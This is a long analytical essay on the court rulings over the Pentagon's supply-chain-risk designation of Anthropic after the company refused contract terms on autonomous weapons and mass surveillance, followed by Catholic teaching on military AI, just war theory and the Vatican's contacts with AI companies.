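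This argument avoids the mistake that defeated the Michael memorandum in California, because it does not depend on Anthropic reaching into a classified system and switching Claude off. A company that decides what a model will refuse has shaped the model's behaviour before delivering it, and under Section 4713 it is enough that "any person" might "manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The supplier need not be an enemy and, on Katsas's reading, apparently need not act in secret either.

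He left the balancing of risks to the Pentagon, since deciding how much uncertainty to accept from a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The Clearinghouse quotes the conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judges are poorly placed to estimate how a language model will behave in combat, so some deference on the size of the risk is surely right. Whether a court should also defer on what the statute means is a harder question. If the statute does not cover openly stated restrictions, the secretary's expertise in weighing them is irrelevant.

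Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. Katsas held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair opportunity to object. On the free speech claim, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favours more regulation of AI.

### Henderson's dissent

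The Clearinghouse's summary says Henderson argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", because the majority ruled for the Pentagon on that ground and it would be a strange reason to dissent. "Did not" also fits her hostility to the designation at the argument in May.

If so, two of the four judges who ruled on the merits thought that openly refusing a contract term does not make a supplier a security risk. Lin said this about Section 3252, and Henderson said it about Section 4713, which is worded more loosely. Henderson's vote in April to leave the designation in place is consistent with that view, because a judge may doubt that a measure is lawful and still hesitate to suspend it in wartime before hearing the full case.

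### Where the rulings conflict

Several of the differences come from the statutes. Lin could rely on the word "adversary" in Section 3252, but Section 4713 doesn't contain it. Her objection that the wrong official assessed the risk was based on a regulation for Section 3252. She also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the Washington court didn't defend either in its ruling. A judge could consistently hold that the Section 4713 designation was lawful and that everything else the government did to Anthropic was unlawful.

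The two rulings cannot be reconciled on motive. Lin found that Hegseth's officials acted largely because Anthropic had criticised them in public, while Katsas found that they acted because it would not sign. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, so it is hard to believe that he was punishing speech in one and protecting the supply chain in the other.

The two findings concern different speech, though. Katsas contrasted the contract dispute with Anthropic's longstanding support for AI regulation. Lin focused more narrowly on the company's decision to make its dispute with the Pentagon public. The Pentagon could have tolerated Anthropic's views on regulation and still objected to the interviews.

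The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin gave little weight to Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which came from the commercial model. She saw only an executive's question about the overseas operation, which Amodei had answered before the designation by telling the Pentagon that he had no objection. Katsas called this a dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain. Amodei's assurance should have settled what Anthropic thought its terms allowed, though an official could still have been uneasy.

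The courts disagreed more narrowly on due process. Both accepted that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing, but they differed on when it should take place. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received Hegseth's letter on 4 March but did not receive the determination behind it until 19 March, by which time the exclusion was already in force. Section 4713 allows that order of events if the national security interest is urgent. Lin saw no urgency in the same dispute that month, and a six-month period for phasing out Claude does not suggest much urgency. The *Hesai* decision also supports her view. The day after it came out, Anthropic wrote to the D.C. Circuit about a new precedent, almost certainly *Hesai*.

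Neither ruling binds the other court. A D.C. Circuit decision controls future cases in that circuit and can influence courts elsewhere, while a trial judge's opinion binds only the parties. Appeals from Judge Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. If that court agreed with her about the government's motive, the Supreme Court would have a reason to hear the case.

### What remains in force

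| Measure | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Set aside by Lin, and the government no longer defends it |
| Section 3252 designation | Set aside by Lin |
| Section 4713 designation | In force, upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies that want its products, and companies with military contracts can use Claude in the rest of their business. The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Press Rundown reports that the panel delayed the effect of its decision, as appeals courts commonly do while the losing side considers a further challenge. The designation stays in force during the delay because the same judges had already refused to suspend it.

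The scope of the exclusion is less certain. In California, government lawyers said that a contractor could use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system without breaching the Section 3252 designation, though the Pentagon might forbid this in some other way, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. Lin has since set that designation aside, and the lawyers' assurances do not settle how far Section 4713 reaches. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at another firm, Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Cautious companies may well do so, even where the law does not require it.

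Neither court gave Anthropic a right to keep the Pentagon as a customer while maintaining its limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling lets the government stop buying from a company that refuses its terms, but protects the company from further punishment, such as a ban on its dealings with third parties. This protection is important but only partly addresses the pressure that Bishop Tighe described in Rome, because a large customer that can lawfully leave still has a great deal of influence.

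### Criticism of the rulings

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wrote the only brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted Lin's view that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage, found none, and did not consider that a supplier acting in good faith on firm principles could also leave the military without a tool it needs.

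Thayer's argument fairly describes the Pentagon's difficulty and is a good reason to change suppliers. But Congress made sabotage and subversion the test under Section 3252, and Lin had to apply it. Ordinary procurement law already allowed the Pentagon to end its contract, and she noted that the Pentagon also has ways to deal with risky subcontractors. Thayer's argument would be stronger if the Pentagon had considered those options and recorded why they fell short.

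An early analysis in Lawfare took a position between those of the two courts. It accepted that Claude raised real questions about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but argued that the designation went beyond the statute and that Hegseth's public statements might defeat the government's defence. That forecast was accurate for San Francisco, but in Washington the statements were not enough for Anthropic to prevail.

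Critics of the Washington ruling have focused on how the majority read the Act. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision even though Congress's own words showed what threats the law was meant to address. The definition's wording partly supports him. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Judges often interpret a general phrase by the specific ones before it, and every item on that list is something a hostile party secretly does to a customer. But Congress chose "any person" in 2018 although the older law used the narrower word "adversary", and the majority could reasonably give that choice some effect.

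The breadth of the majority's reading is a bigger problem. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and no one can fully predict how any of these models will behave. OpenAI, by its own account of its filters, has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. If trained refusals and unpredictable behaviour amount to a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could designate any of its current suppliers. It would still have to find in writing that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would suffice, but with judges as deferential as Katsas and Rao, those findings would not be much of an obstacle. A supplier that wanted to object would have to consider that it might be designated.

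### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. Former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and the Catholic scholars filed briefs in support a week later (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

Courts of appeals grant few petitions for the full court to rehear a case. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the judges may be more reluctant to intervene in military procurement. Still, a divided panel, a contrary ruling in California and a definition that could cover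 a whole industry are the kind of features that persuade a full court to rehear a case. The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold since the spring because both sides asked to wait for the Washington ruling. Lin's final judgment in August superseded that injunction, so the government would have to challenge that judgment to revive Trump's order or the Section 3252 designation.

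## The Catholic argument about AI in war and surveillance

The judges had to decide whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully, not whether the company was morally right to keep its two limits. Bishop Tighe's apparent sympathy for Anthropic makes sense only if the company was right. The Church had already published most of the argument that it was. The fullest version is the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note of 117 numbered paragraphs that Tighe signed.

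The two dicasteries that issued the note wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops (paragraph 5). It contains principles but few rules that a defence ministry could copy into a contract.

### Intelligence and responsibility

The dicasteries first distinguish two meanings of "intelligence". Human intelligence, they write, belongs to the whole person, including the emotions and the moral and religious sense. Engineers call a machine intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them (paragraphs 10 and 11). AI therefore has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12). It has no body or life history from which to learn what an illness or a reconciliation means. The dicasteries conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (paragraph 35).

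Many philosophers and computer scientists would dispute the claim that machines cannot think. Paragraph 8's description of the technology is also out of date. It covers "narrow" systems that each do one job, such as translating or predicting a storm's path, whereas Claude did many kinds of work for the Pentagon.

The argument about weapons depends on who can answer for a decision, so it does not need the claim about thinking. Paragraph 39 limits moral agency to human beings, who act freely and accept the consequences. A machine might sort targets more accurately than a lieutenant, but nobody can put it on trial. The dicasteries also make a claim about AI's ability in paragraph 32, writing that it "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" allows for improvement, but paragraph 39 has no such qualification, so a better model would not weaken it.

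If machines cannot be responsible, people must be. In paragraph 46, the dicasteries assign responsibility first to those who develop, produce, manage and oversee AI systems, and users share it. Anyone who hands a task to AI and acts on the result remains responsible for the power they delegated. Blame can still be hard to place, because engineers often cannot reconstruct how a neural network reached its answer. Paragraph 44 therefore calls for accountability at every stage and places ultimate responsibility on human decision-makers.

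Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, and it kills a family in a farm lorry. The developer did not know about the valley, the commander never saw the lorry, and the drone cannot be held responsible. Armies already hold commanders responsible for the forces they send out, so the commander would still face an inquiry. But the commander would answer for putting whoever was in the valley at risk, and nobody would have considered whether it was right to fire at that lorry.

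### Weapons and surveillance in the note

In paragraphs 98 to 103, which deal with war, the dicasteries accept that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and ensure security. They ask for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" when anyone builds it into weapons. These paragraphs do not rule out most of what Claude did for the Pentagon.

Paragraph 100 is much harsher on lethal autonomous weapons, calling them a "cause for grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It repeats Pope Francis's call to reconsider their development and prohibit their use, beginning with greater human control, and quotes his statement that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

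In paragraphs 90 to 94, the dicasteries argue that personal data gives whoever holds it power over the person it describes. Records of where people go and whom they write to reveal their relationships, and some records come close to revealing their conscience. Privacy protects people's freedom to speak, decide and form relationships without undue control. The dicasteries also warn that governments can use surveillance to control how believers practise their faith, and they note that AI can infer a person's habits and thinking from very little information. Amodei raises much the same concern with his example of purchased records that add up to an account of someone's life.

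Under paragraph 93, surveillance is unjustifiable if its purpose is to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many, but AI can have legitimate uses. A Pentagon lawyer could accept that test, because an agency hunting foreign spies does not aim to restrict anyone's freedom, even if it reads a million innocent people's records. Paragraph 94 is harder to avoid. It rejects equating a person with a set of data and warns against letting algorithms judge people by their past behaviour. An analyst who has Claude profile everyone at a political meeting is doing much of this, whatever the motive.

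The "wisdom of the heart" that Tighe recommended in Rome appears in paragraphs 114 to 116. The dicasteries write that it connects decisions with their consequences and that nobody can get it from a machine. For believers it is also a matter of grace. Without the theology, it resembles what soldiers mean by good judgement. An officer who has it will ask whether a target is legitimate, and also what the strike will do to a village in the following year. This helps explain why the Church wants a person to make the decision, but it doesn't specify how much time or information that person needs.

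### The just war conditions

The paragraphs on war draw on the just war tradition, which has its roots in the writings of St Augustine. In *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons*, Charles Camosy discusses the tradition with Jeffrey Bishop, a professor of philosophy and theology at Saint Louis University. Jeffrey Bishop argues that peace is the goal of every political community and that war can only be a means to it. The earliest Christians tended towards pacifism, and he thinks anyone who defends a war has to take that starting point seriously.

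The just war tradition sets conditions for going to war (*jus ad bellum*) and for conduct in war (*jus in bello*). For going to war, The Washington Stand, an American Christian news site, lists legitimate authority, just cause, right intention and last resort, which Thomas Aquinas and later writers developed from Augustine's reasoning. During war, soldiers must not target noncombatants, a rule theologians call discrimination, and must use force proportionate to a legitimate military goal. For example, an army may destroy a bridge that enemy tanks are using even if a watchman might die, but it may not destroy a town to hit one tank.

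*Antiqua et nova* relies mostly on the first group. In paragraph 99 the dicasteries argue that autonomous weapons make war more viable, and so work against the principle that war should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. They cite paragraphs 2308 to 2310 of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. A government that risks no soldiers has less to explain to its voters and may give up on diplomacy sooner.

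This argument is too broad because it applies to almost anything that protects an army's own troops. Body armour and long-range missiles also make war less dangerous for the side that has them. The dicasteries partly acknowledge this by quoting Francis's complaint that remote-controlled weapons, which still have human operators, have produced a "cold and detached approach" to war. The argument gives a reason to worry about autonomous weapons, but not one specific to them. The friend-of-the-court brief that 14 Catholic scholars filed in March 2026 uses the second group of conditions instead and reaches a firmer conclusion.

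### The Holy See at the United Nations, and the encyclical

The Holy See had been making its case to governments for more than a decade before the seminar. As a permanent observer at the United Nations, it can speak in debates but does not vote. The scholars' brief traces its opposition to autonomous weapons to at least November 2013. In October 2022 its mission told a UN disarmament debate that states should shield citizens from intrusive surveillance, according to a note in *Antiqua et nova*. In April 2024 the mission said that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" able to comply with the laws of war.

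Brendan McGuire (2026), a priest in Silicon Valley, reports that the Holy See's representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. The scholars' brief dates the call to February 2026, weeks before Tighe spoke. Governments can later lift a moratorium, so it is a weaker demand than the prohibition Francis wanted. It might also be easier to obtain, since a state can accept it without conceding that the weapons are always wrong.

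In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo wrote that military AI had "worsened the tragedy of armed conflict", McGuire reports. Leo called the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines "an unprecedented and destructive betrayal" of the humanist principles on which civilisation depends. By the time Tighe mentioned Anthropic, the Vatican had therefore opposed autonomous weapons in a document, a papal message and its diplomatic position, though none of these specified what a company should put in a contract.

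Leo signed his encyclical on AI, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on 15 May, after the seminar. The Vatican published it on 25 May, and an Anthropic co-founder was among the speakers at the presentation. Publication came twelve weeks after Tighe's talk, so the encyclical is not a sound basis for interpreting his remark. It carries more authority than *Antiqua et nova* because an encyclical is the pope's own formal teaching.

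Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", and Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical about the upheavals of the industrial revolution. Many people regard that letter as the beginning of modern Catholic social teaching. The date suggests that Leo sees AI as a social question on the scale of industrialization, with weapons as one part of it.

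In June, an article in The Washington Stand attacked the encyclical's treatment of war. The writer accepted that every Christian could honour the desire for peace, but argued that Leo had misunderstood the just war tradition, in which every condition restrains power. The writer also thought the timing was bad, because AI is changing warfare faster than any diplomatic instrument can follow.

The first point does not help the Pentagon much, because a tradition designed to restrain power is an odd reason to remove restraints on weapons. The second point is more serious. It could be a reason to value restraints that can take effect without a treaty, including national laws and companies' terms of sale, but those bind only one side.

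American Catholics were arguing about war before the encyclical appeared. On 15 April Bishop Massa, who chairs the US bishops' doctrine committee, issued a reminder that the Church has taught just war theory "for over a thousand years". According to Ham's personal blog, politicians in Washington were then disagreeing about the pope's public comments. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the nation's right to self-defence and said people of good faith could debate the issues.

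### The scholars' brief

Fourteen scholars, who signed as the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), applied this teaching to the Anthropic dispute. They filed their brief on 13 March and a version for the D.C. Circuit three days later. Four of them wrote the substance: Camosy of the Catholic University of America, Joseph Vukov of Loyola University Chicago, Brian Boyd and Brian Patrick Green. All 14 state in a footnote that they speak as individuals and do not represent the Church.

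Two of the four had ties to Tighe or Anthropic. Vukov belongs to the AI research group of Tighe's dicastery. Green had commented on Claude's constitution at Anthropic's request, according to the National Catholic Register's *Anthropic’s Break With the Pentagon Ignites AI Ethics Debate*. These ties do not weaken the reasoning, but they mean that the brief and Tighe's remark came partly from the same small group of people. The signatories said they were not generally partial to Anthropic, and they hold different views about AI. Zeale reported that they wanted to support a principled stance and did not necessarily support the company.

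Their premise is that humans must remain responsible for decisions affecting human life, freedom and dignity. They add that being technically possible or legal is not enough to make a use of a tool appropriate. This directly opposes the "all lawful uses" term.

One of the scholars' two arguments about surveillance concerns privacy. They argue that personal communication exists for the sake of human relationships, which rest on the dignity of the people in them, and that a government that collects private communications for another purpose treats people as objects and their relationships as sources of data. The scholars concede that privacy is not an absolute right in Catholic teaching, but say that mass surveillance by the Pentagon "clearly oversteps" it.

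The brief quotes the Catechism's statement that nobody is bound to reveal the truth to someone with no right to know it. That tells people what they may keep to themselves, but the brief needs a further argument to show what a government may not find out, so the word "clearly" is too strong. The focus on communications also leaves out much of what worried Amodei, such as purchased location and browsing records.

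The other argument uses subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest and most local competent body should handle a matter. The scholars cite Pius XI's 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno*. Mass surveillance moves the power to watch and judge people from communities and local police to a remote central authority that knows nothing of those people's daily lives. In the scholars' view, this disempowers individuals and local governments and can be a step towards totalitarianism.

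This argument fits Amodei's example better, because it applies to any kind of record. But the word "competent" limits it. A town council cannot do counterintelligence, so the principle leaves that to the national government. The principle also gives little reason to object to local surveillance. The National Catholic Register describes how Flock Safety, a private company, gives American law enforcement AI-processed data from hundreds of thousands of cameras. A city that watched all its own residents this way would satisfy subsidiarity but still offend against their dignity, so the scholars need both arguments.

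The scholars argue that using a lethal autonomous weapon could never meet the conditions of a just war. Under *jus in bello*, an attack must be proportionate and must respect the immunity of noncombatants. They say a violent act is just only if a human being makes a "particular judgment" on each point. These judgments are prudential, meaning that they require practical wisdom about the situation, and are "not mere pattern matching". A lethal autonomous weapon attacks without a human making them.

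They add other objections that they consider less authoritative. Autonomous weapons obscure who is responsible and speed up military decisions, perhaps until no human can take part. They also bypass the careful deliberation that matters of life and death deserve.

In the Washington version of the brief, the scholars backed Anthropic's unsuccessful request to suspend the designation during the case. The brief concludes that Anthropic behaved as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen" and so was no threat to the supply chain. That inference is weak, because a supplier may be right about ethics and still be one that an army cannot rely on. The brief does not discuss the wording of Section 4713 or whether the Pentagon followed the required procedure. Camosy later said that the group had left the legal arguments to others.

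### Would a perfectly reliable weapon be acceptable?

The scholars oppose these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". Whether their argument supports a complete ban depends on what counts as a particular judgement.

Once all the civilians have left a strip of land beside a river, a commander might order a drone to destroy any tank that crosses the river in the next hour. The drone would select and attack the tank without further human approval, but the commander would already have considered the military value of stopping tanks there and the danger to civilians, and limited the order accordingly. An artillery officer who shells a crossroads at night makes much the same judgment and may never see who is there. If a just attack required someone to look at each target, much ordinary artillery fire would be unjust, and the scholars do not suggest that it is.

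If judgement in advance can be enough, some autonomous weapons pass the test and others plainly fail it. A commander who released the same drone over a province for a month would know almost nothing about the people it would kill. The argument is therefore stronger against weapons with broad freedom to choose their targets than against the drone at the river.

The Holy See's diplomatic language leaves some room for this distinction. Its 2024 statement objected to autonomous weapons "that lack the appropriate human control", which could allow for different degrees of control. Francis's sentence about machines choosing to kill does not allow for degrees, although one could argue about whether the drone or the commander makes the choice at the river. Anthropic's limit is clearer than either and would have ruled out both drones.

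Jeffrey Bishop presents the case for autonomous weapons before answering it. Supporters think these weapons could be more precise, kill fewer civilians and perhaps fewer soldiers on both sides, and end wars sooner. They also argue that the weapons would remove human error and frailty, and that machines might have prevented a massacre like My Lai, where American soldiers killed Vietnamese civilians in 1968.

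Jeffrey Bishop replies that human beings also bring mercy and compassion to war. A good officer may see a way to avoid killing enemy soldiers he could lawfully kill, and Bishop doubts that a statistical model would find it. Some officers do act this way, but Bishop is comparing the machine with a virtuous and experienced leader. The fairer comparison is with ordinary soldiers who are frightened and have not slept. If a weapon killed half as many civilians as those soldiers did, the people it spared would have a strong claim against anyone who wanted to ban it.

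At that point the Catholic argument cannot rely on outcomes. Its defenders have to say that it is wrong to kill someone when no responsible person has judged the killing justified, even if fewer people die overall. Many people have a similar intuition about criminal trials, and would object to a machine that convicted defendants on its own even if it made fewer mistakes than juries. Others will think that a principle that leads to more innocent deaths needs a better defence than an intuition. Better engineering will not settle this disagreement, because it is about a basic question in ethics.

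Camosy takes the principle further than his co-signatories. In The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, he says he is not sure that "war" is the right word for a drone swarm deciding who lives and dies, because in the tradition war has always meant a human enterprise. This argument could easily backfire, because someone might conclude that the rules of war do not apply to something that is not war.

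Jeffrey Bishop also argues that people in power overestimate how just they are, and that every tool creates a desire to use it. A government might sincerely promise to use autonomous weapons only in narrow cases and then widen those cases under pressure. This risk exists however well the weapons perform, so it is a reason for caution about the drone at the river too, even if the first commander to use it does nothing wrong.

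### Where Anthropic and the Church disagree

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough. The National Catholic Register quotes Amodei as saying that the company is not "categorically against fully autonomous weapons" and that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". In their brief, the scholars call their own stance "more strident" than Anthropic's, but they agree with Amodei that using the present technology for autonomous targeting would be highly imprudent. They contrast this with the driverless car company Waymo, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

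McGuire overlooks this difference when he argues that Anthropic's limits "were moral absolutes" and that the Church had already said so. This cannot be true of the weapons limit, because a moral absolute would still apply after a model passed a test. His description fits the surveillance limit better, since Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly on principle. McGuire is also not neutral, since he says he wrote a book in collaboration with Claude.

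Anthropic's position and Francis's support the same clause for now, but they would diverge as the technology improved. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, whereas Francis wanted governments to reconsider developing them at all. A Catholic who supported the company in March 2026 for refusing to build such weapons might later have to oppose it for helping to build them.

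Anthropic's surveillance limit covers Americans, while *Antiqua et nova* bases privacy on a dignity that belongs to every person, and its paragraph 91 extends the right to all people. By that reasoning, using Claude to compile files on the whole population of a foreign city would be as wrong as doing it in Chicago. Anthropic's contract depended on a distinction between citizens and foreigners that the Church's argument does not provide. Governments usually make that distinction, and a country does owe its own citizens particular protection from its own state.

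Anthropic's limits also don't address whether a war should be fought at all, which is the first question of the just war tradition. The company left that judgement to the government. The National Catholic Register notes that the military reportedly used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war in Iran. A Catholic who thought either operation unjust would find Claude's part in planning it troubling even if a human approved every strike.

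### Who should decide

*Antiqua et nova* gives companies moral duties. It says responsibility starts with developers, and paragraph 110 lists corporations alongside governments and international organisations among those who should ensure that AI serves the good of all, each at its "proper level". It does not say what that level is for a corporation that sells to an army.

Camosy tries to fill that gap. In the interview with The Catholic University of America, he says that a corporation is not a person in the full moral sense, but that the people who run it form intentions and are responsible for what it makes. He appeals to stewardship, the idea that people do not ultimately own what they create and must answer to God for its use. He compares Anthropic to a Catholic hospital that dispenses contraceptive pills for approved medical purposes. If a federal contract required the hospital to prescribe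 them as birth control, he argues, its leaders should refuse.

The comparison will persuade people who already think such a hospital should be free to refuse, including many American conservatives who might otherwise side with the Pentagon. But it is imperfect, because the hospital's own doctors would have to write the prescriptions, while Pentagon staff would use Claude. Moral theologians generally treat doing a wrong and supplying the means for it as different degrees of involvement. Supplying the means can still be wrong, but the supplier has to consider how likely the misuse is and how much good it would give up by refusing.

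The opposing argument is about authority. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* calls Anthropic's prohibitions extremely vague and warns that they could give a private company more authority over an agency responsible for national security. A Catholic could base the same objection on the just war tradition, which reserves the decision to wage war to legitimate public authority. The Washington Stand explains that this condition exists to stop private actors from going to war over personal grievances.

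For centuries the tradition deferred heavily to that authority. Soldiers were presumed to have to accept their ruler's judgement about a war and to bear no guilt if it was unjust, according to an article from Santa Clara University. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a soldier says that obedience to the king "wipes the crime of it out of us". The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops held from 1962 to 1965, moved the responsibility for judging whether a war is just. It is hard to see how an engineer could now owe the state more deference than a soldier does.

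The condition of legitimate authority also concerns who may start a war, and a company that declines to supply a weapon is not starting one. Anthropic could not prevent the Pentagon from buying other models or building its own. The objection is stronger against a supplier that stays in the contract and keeps its conditions, because commanders then have to plan around them. Conscience is a good reason for refusing to take part, but a weaker reason for expecting the government to keep buying. Zeale reports that the government described its actions as exercising a right not to contract, and neither the brief nor Camosy's interview disputes that right.

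Camosy also said that "to a certain extent" he understood the government's frustration. He expected that removing Claude from its systems would take months of tedious work.

Relying on corporate conscience is also risky because the next supplier may have different principles. A company could refuse on principle to let its AI help defend a particular ally, or to support a war that Catholic teaching would consider just. In paragraph 53, the dicasteries worry about the power that a few large companies hold over AI, and Anthropic is one of those companies. The dicasteries look mainly to public rules. Paragraph 46 asks for regulation that keeps every legal entity accountable, and paragraph 93 gives regulators the job of watching for excessive surveillance. In 2023, Francis had called for an international treaty on AI.

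McGuire accepts that companies should not permanently replace democratic lawmaking. He defends Anthropic on the grounds that Congress had not acted and existing law did not forbid the mass surveillance that AI had made feasible. That is a reasonable case for holding a limit until legislators decide. If they allow what Anthropic forbade, his argument also commits him to accepting their decision as the public rule, although a Catholic engineer could still refuse to work on such systems.

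## How the Church tries to influence AI companies

Until legislators decide what AI companies may sell to an army, the Church can only try to persuade the companies themselves. Bishop Tighe told the seminar that the Church could draw on its "moral authority" and its ability to bring qualified people together. Church officials have used both to try to influence the technology industry since 2016, and Tighe has taken part from the beginning.

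### The Minerva Dialogues

Every year, Vatican officials, theologians and philosophers meet privately with Silicon Valley executives in Rome. The meetings are named after Santa Maria sopra Minerva, the church beside the Dominican library where the first was held. In 1633, inquisitors made Galileo renounce his astronomy in the same complex. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and invested early in OpenAI, told The Atlantic that it felt "a little bit weird" to walk in voluntarily past portraits of inquisitors.

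Accounts differ on how the meetings began. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work*, Hoffman and other executives approached a French priest, Éric Salobir, at a conference near San Francisco and asked how to contact the Vatican. According to The Atlantic, Salobir came to Hoffman's doorstep. Through the meetings, the executives could show that they took ethics seriously, and the Church could win back some of the influence it had lost through scandal and secularism.

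Past participants include Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The sessions are private, so outsiders know them mostly through anecdotes. Hoffman remembers suggesting that AI might one day be a better judge than a human, and a Catholic participant asking whether people have "a right to be judged by humans". The Catholic scholars who supported Anthropic in court raise a similar objection to autonomous weapons. Tighe recalls that a session on AI in medical diagnosis left him thinking about how unequal health systems would give the benefits to some patients and leave others further behind.

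Some business people told Pope Francis that the Church needed to think about AI more deliberately, and around 2018 he asked Tighe to develop and maintain these contacts. Brian Green, the Santa Clara University ethicist who later co-wrote the scholars' brief, had heard that Francis also wanted American Jesuit universities to work on the subject, according to Religion News Service's *Why Anthropic is helping unveil the pope's new encyclical on AI* (2026). Santa Clara, one of those universities, became a second base for the talks. Tighe worked there with Green and with Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest, who had been a technology executive before his ordination.

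The dialogues produced these relationships and, by Hoffman's account, made some executives think harder, but they have not led to any public commitment that an outsider could check. Google and Microsoft both accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use terms in the spring of 2026. Ten years of dialogue had not made it normal for AI companies to refuse such terms. Schmidt no longer ran Google by then, and nobody has reported what he or Scott thought of the terms.

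### The Rome Call

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics and asked companies to sign it. Microsoft and IBM were among the signatories, according to *Dios e IA*, a report by the news agency AFP that the Mexican site Update Me carried in September 2026.

According to Catholic News Agency's summary, the Rome Call says that AI should include everyone, serve the good of humankind and care for the planet. It says people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and that the technology should empower rather than exploit them. The Rome Call also encourages new forms of regulation, above all for facial recognition, to promote compliance with ethical principles.

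That last request points to the weakness of the whole Rome Call. Signing it creates no duty that a court or the Vatican could enforce, and its principles are so general that it would be hard to show a signatory had broken them. None of the recommendations that Catholic News Agency lists concerns weapons, so Microsoft could agree to supply the Pentagon's classified networks without contradicting what it had signed. The Pentagon had no reason to object to the Rome Call, whereas it fought Anthropic's two limits for months. Those limits were much narrower, but they were in a contract and named particular uses.

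Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, defended the initiative in May 2026, saying that it "finds very strong confirmation today" (Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026)). He meant that the debate had shown its principles to be relevant, not that the signatories had kept to them. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who heads the Pontifical Academy of Theology, said the same month that the Pope would show that an ethical code for AI is not enough (Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026)).

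### Tighe's link with Anthropic

Advice to a single company can be much more specific than a declaration. In December 2025, Green and McGuire visited Anthropic's offices for an exploratory meeting that the company had requested, according to an AFP story carried by Update Me. They returned with Tighe in January and several times in the following months. Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist representatives sometimes joined them.

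Tighe told Taboada Castillo that the contact began because Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, was eager to talk to someone from the Catholic world and get feedback. "So we met with him informally," Tighe said. He was struck by the "absolute sincerity" of Olah's wish that Claude should serve people and do no harm.

Anthropic published Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. On its title page, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks "external reviewers" for contributions and feedback, and it names them in the acknowledgements at the end. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the acknowledgements on the day of publication, counted fifteen names and noticed that two of the reviewers, Tighe and McGuire, were Catholic clergy.

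The thanks do not show that Tighe had much effect on the text. If AFP's chronology is complete, he had at most three weeks between his first visit and publication, enough time to comment on a draft but not to change its direction. He also claims only a modest role. He said that Claude's makers had largely taken a utilitarian approach, which judges actions by their consequences, and had tried to make the model behave by imposing rules, but had concluded "on their own" that rules were not enough. He said he advised them to listen to more perspectives to reach a fuller understanding of what is good for human beings.

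Olah gave the Church more credit, telling The Atlantic that Catholic thought had informed some of Anthropic's ethical commitments, though the article does not specify which. The two limits cannot have come from these meetings, because they were already in the Pentagon's terms in the spring of 2025, months before Green first visited Anthropic.

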